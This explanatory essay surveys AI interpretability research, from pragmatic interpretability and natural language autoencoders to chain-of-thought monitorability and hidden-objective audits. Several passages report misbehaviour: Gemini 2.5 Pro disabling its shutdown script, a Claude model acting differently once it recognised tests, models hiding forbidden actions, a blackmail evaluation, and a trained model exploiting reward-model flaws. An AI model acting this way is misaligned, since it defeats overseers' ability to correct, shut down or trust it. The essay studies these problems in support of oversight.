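Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that solutions no physicist can understand are probably coming soon. He would find them unacceptable because he sees the goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. Krenn thinks people can avoid this outcome, and suggests that new tools, perhaps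 AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks.

That would work if the solutions divide into parts that interact weakly. A set of equations might divide this way, but the radio chips that engineers design pixel by pixel may not, since even the engineers couldn't say why the shapes worked.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the chess study, has taken a different approach to the problem by shifting her interpretability work toward teaching people at least part of what a network has learned. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not alone. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's concepts were most likely to fall within their zone. Weaker players might need other ways of learning, or a series of easier concepts first.

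The approach may not transfer to science. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. A grandmaster can win games with a reliable feel for a position, but a physicist with a reliable feel for the right answer would still need an argument that others could check. Chess answers can also be marked quickly because AlphaZero is known to play better than any person, while marking an answer in an unsolved part of physics might take an experiment.

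Kim accepts that researchers may not learn anything from complex scientific networks. She wants to try anyway, partly because she hopes her young children will be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply.

### Proofs that get shorter

Recent mathematics shows that the first solution a machine produces may be far from the most readable one. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the AI model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, or 340,000 pages at 50 lines per page, and was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification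 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even the shortened proof would fill about 1,500 pages, and shortening a proof can make it harder to read by hiding steps that people need, as with the two programs for rule 30. But the reduction shows that the problem didn't require most of the original length, so a machine's first solution can be much more complicated than it has to be.

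There is a different kind of gap between checking that a counterexample works and understanding why it exists or how anyone might have thought of it. In 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that verifying it takes very little time but that brute force would almost certainly not have found it.

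These proofs and counterexamples are the networks' outputs, not their internal workings. Someone could understand every line of the shorter proof without knowing how Claude found it. Mathematicians can rewrite a proof freely and keep any version that passes the checks, but a simpler account of a network's mechanism also has to match what the network does.

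## Can interpretability keep up?

People can learn useful things about a mechanism without understanding all of it. Thompson and Layzell never found out how their tone circuit keeps time, but they learned enough to conclude that it was unlikely to fail suddenly. Whether interpretability can keep up with more capable AI systems therefore depends on whether people want a full account of a model's mechanism, answers to specific questions about it, or just warning signs that something is wrong.

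In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a major security flaw into important monitoring code. A warning system would raise an alarm when the model wrote the flawed line. Answering a chosen question would establish whether the model was confused or added the flaw on purpose. A full account would explain how the model computes everything it writes, including that line.

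### How much of a model can researchers trace?

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), comes closest to a full account of a large language model. Researchers build a replacement model, in which transcoders with more readable features replace the layers of neurons. For a single prompt, they then draw a graph of which features activate which others on the way to the next token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that these graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

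The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be lower in ordinary use. A person also needed a few hours to work out a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent can write 10,000 tokens during a task, and each token has its own graph. At two hours per graph, one person would need about ten working years to read them all. People could read only some of the graphs, but they would need some idea of where the problem is to choose the right ones.

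Other methods that aim to explain a model fully, such as parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training, are still limited to small models. Even if most neurons are understandable, as Cammarata argues, researchers would still have to explain how those neurons work together.

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. It reports unsolved problems at every step. It also describes the opposite approach, in which people who already know what they want to ask start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that represent it.

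Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected mechanistic interpretability altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They compared neural networks to complex systems such as brains and the weather, which people don't usually come to understand by tracing every part. They argued that there may be no explanation of a terabyte-sized model that a person could grasp, so researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns in the activity of the whole network.

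Their argument doesn't depend on the mismatch thesis, since a model could take too long to explain just because it stores so many facts. It also doesn't rule out the other two kinds of keeping up, since a forecaster can predict rain from pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

Nanda once hoped for a full account but has also given up on it. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy internals to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025, summarizes him as warning that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

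### Why two laboratories changed direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse engineering of models. In December 2025, it explained its switch to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future systems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are related tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

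Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce their reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more from trying them on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

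Linear probes and steering vectors often did better than sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are good for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but perform worse than these simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are interested in.

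The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what its developers intend, the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts,

v = activations for "this is a test" − activations for "this is a real user",

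and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers had answered an important question with very little understanding of the mechanism.

In another case, DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down while it was solving math problems. Instead of looking inside the model, they read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down had absolute priority, the model always complied.

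Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing networks into parts and explaining how those parts interact, but now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The table sorts some of the two teams' reasons for the change by whether they concern legibility or urgency.

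| Reason | Source | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Features overlap, even across layers | Google DeepMind | legibility |
| When researchers disable one part, others compensate | Google DeepMind | legibility |
| Sparse autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of going away | Google DeepMind | legibility or a poor tool |
| Agents work in many steps, with random choices and outside tools | Google DeepMind | legibility |
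| Very capable AI may be only two to five years away | Google DeepMind | urgency |
| Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down | Lindsey | urgency |
| Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions | Lindsey | urgency |

The reasons about urgency would apply even if networks were fairly easy to read, because a full account would still take years. Of the other reasons, the strongest evidence that networks are hard to read is that their parts compensate for one another. The parts interact strongly, so researchers can't find out what one does just by switching it off. Thompson had the same difficulty in the corner of his chip where no single cell seemed to matter.

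The success of linear probes is some evidence that interpretability can keep up. A linear probe can detect a concept only if the network represents it in a fairly simple form. So when a probe beats a sparse autoencoder, the result counts against the autoencoder as a tool, but it also shows that at least one concept inside the network is easy to find.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Some researchers think the change could cause the field to miss its best ideas. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. Another, apparently Hendrycks, thanks Nanda for changing course openly and says the outcome was foreseeable because the field had let one approach dominate for years.

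*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers always compare interpretability with methods that don't look inside the model, the projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* adds that DeepMind's team doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The team does recognize the danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a test but fail against real deception.

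The pragmatic approach allows for a full account, provided that the work leads to results people can test. At the time of the announcement, reverse engineering was still the larger field. The *Reverse engineering* page of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it occupied the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, compared with the survey's estimate of 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

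### Putting activations into words

The outputs of sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing don't speak for themselves, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, because people still have to interpret them. A newer method has a language model do this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and describes them in English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h, and the researchers measure success by

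1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Gradient descent had found a code that worked well but meant nothing to people, much as it does in ordinary networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on readable summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far. Its writing still got worse as training continued.

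Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French only slightly reduced the score, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

The descriptions have already helped solve practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

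The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the other rhyme words. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second test, the prompt asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

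### What a fluent translation can hide

The verbalizer's output also contains fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, the output included the name of a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

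These checks compare the description with the text the model has read. Claims about what the model is "thinking" matter most for safety, but nobody can check them in the same way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts people want to monitor, and that researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.

A fluent description can also hide the mismatch between the network's concepts and ours. If a model uses a concept that has no name in English, the verbalizer still has to produce an English sentence, probably about the nearest familiar concept. The reader would see a plausible explanation and no sign that anything was missing. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and that part could include unfamiliar concepts. Sparse autoencoders leave out information too, but when one finds a feature that nobody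 can name, researchers can at least see that they don't understand it.

Even a good score shows only that the description was sufficient for the reconstructor. The reconstructor is a modified copy of the network under study, so it shares many of that network's concepts. A person has different knowledge and may get much less from the same phrase. In terms of conditional description length, the method measures how long a description must be for a near-copy of the network, which could be far shorter than a person would need.

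The initial summaries may add their own bias. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them after reading a text and imagining what a language model would be thinking at that point, so the verbalizer starts by imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" This is convenient for someone with a particular question, but the question can suggest an answer. In tests with Opus 4.6, slight changes in wording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When the researchers asked why the model had answered a question about electronic locks the way it did, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The verbalizer is not given a question that could prompt such an explanation, so Fraser-Taliente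 and colleagues give its unprompted statements more weight.

A simpler readout is less able to add content that isn't in the activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens that uses one fixed linear map per layer to turn activations into a list of words the model may be about to use in its reasoning. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than earlier lenses. But it outputs only single words, so a reader has to guess how they fit together.

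### When is silence reassuring?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive before the tools were ready. He also pointed out that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights.

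For now, the easiest warning signs to read are in a model's chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Lindsey gives two recent examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

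Natural language autoencoders can detect some things that models don't write down. To look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the autoencoder's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, this method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

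Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Steering the model towards the idea of a test increased the share of flagged transcripts, and steering it away reduced the share. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. This is good evidence that the method tracks something real, though it doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test when a transcript is flagged.

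In one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test more often than the method's descriptions did, so the method missed suspicion that the model had openly expressed. One cause was the sampling, since 50 random tokens have only a little more than a one-in-four chance of including any part of a remark that takes up 20 of 3,000 tokens. But descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test either.

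A warning system like this is more informative when it raises an alarm than when it stays silent. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious problem. A tool detects the problem 15% of the time if it exists and gives a false alarm 1% of the time if it doesn't. An alarm raises the probability of a problem from 10% to about 63%, but silence lowers it only to 8.7%.

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still thinks partial tools are worth the investment, because they can help with the systems that come before superintelligence.

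According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Lindsey's update, Anthropic doesn't yet consider tools that read activations reliable enough to be a main safeguard. It uses them to catch problems that might not appear in a model's written reasoning. These tools are useful, but they fall well short of what Amodei hoped to have by 2027.

### Can AI systems do the reading?

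Researchers could also have AI systems read a verbalizer's descriptions. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing one layer over a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens, roughly the length of 40 novels. No person would read that much to investigate a single conversation, but AI agents can search and summarize it. Generating that much text is still a problem, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

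Averaging activations before interpreting them can reduce how much people have to read. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives a separate list of features for each token, so a 300-token answer with 50 active features per token produces 15,000 entries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on the average activations of a whole conversational turn, which would produce 50 entries for the same answer. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

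Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% of the time with averaged ones, probably because ordinary features often contain specific words from the turn. But when asked which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. That preference is the only evidence that the averaged features were better summaries.

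Auditing is a harder test. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a game in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. The model had learned of 52 supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it tried to exploit them. Three of the four teams found the objective.

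In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to an AI agent. The agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws, which is harder than noticing the chocolate. According to *We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. The agent could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

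Automation improved the result, but most attempts still failed. The outcome also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but nothing about reward models. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training, it did well without access to the model's internals, because searching for "reward model" immediately turned up the planted documents.

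According to 新浪网, Anthropic has also made early progress in using AI agents to find the parts of a model involved in some alignment problems.

### Who checks the readings?

AI systems did much of the checking in these experiments too. In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, along with a verbalizer made from the audited model. Two people graded 22 reports and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. For the tests of evaluation awareness, two people checked 186 descriptions and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

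That is a reasonable check on whether the grader understands a description, but not on whether the description is true. The systems are also closely related, so they may share blind spots. If a verbalizer replaces an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one, another Claude model may find the result as convincing as a person would.

Plausibility is a poor test even without this problem. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making thousands of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and test it against specific alternatives. For a tool that reads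 activations, a network with random weights could serve as the dead salmon. If the tool produces an equally plausible explanation for that network, its explanation isn't evidence about the trained one.

An AI reader's explanation is easier to trust if it leads to a prediction that people can check without relying on the reader. The description in the Russian example passed such a test, because it pointed to faulty data that the researchers then found. The description in the reward example passed another, because editing it changed the numbers the model chose. People can check such predictions even when they can't read all the material behind them.

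It is harder to test whether AI readers can find things that people wouldn't think to look for. In the auditing game, researchers plant the hidden objective themselves, so it is something they could describe in words. An agent that succeeds can find an objective of that kind, but it may not be able to recognize or explain a concept that only the network has.
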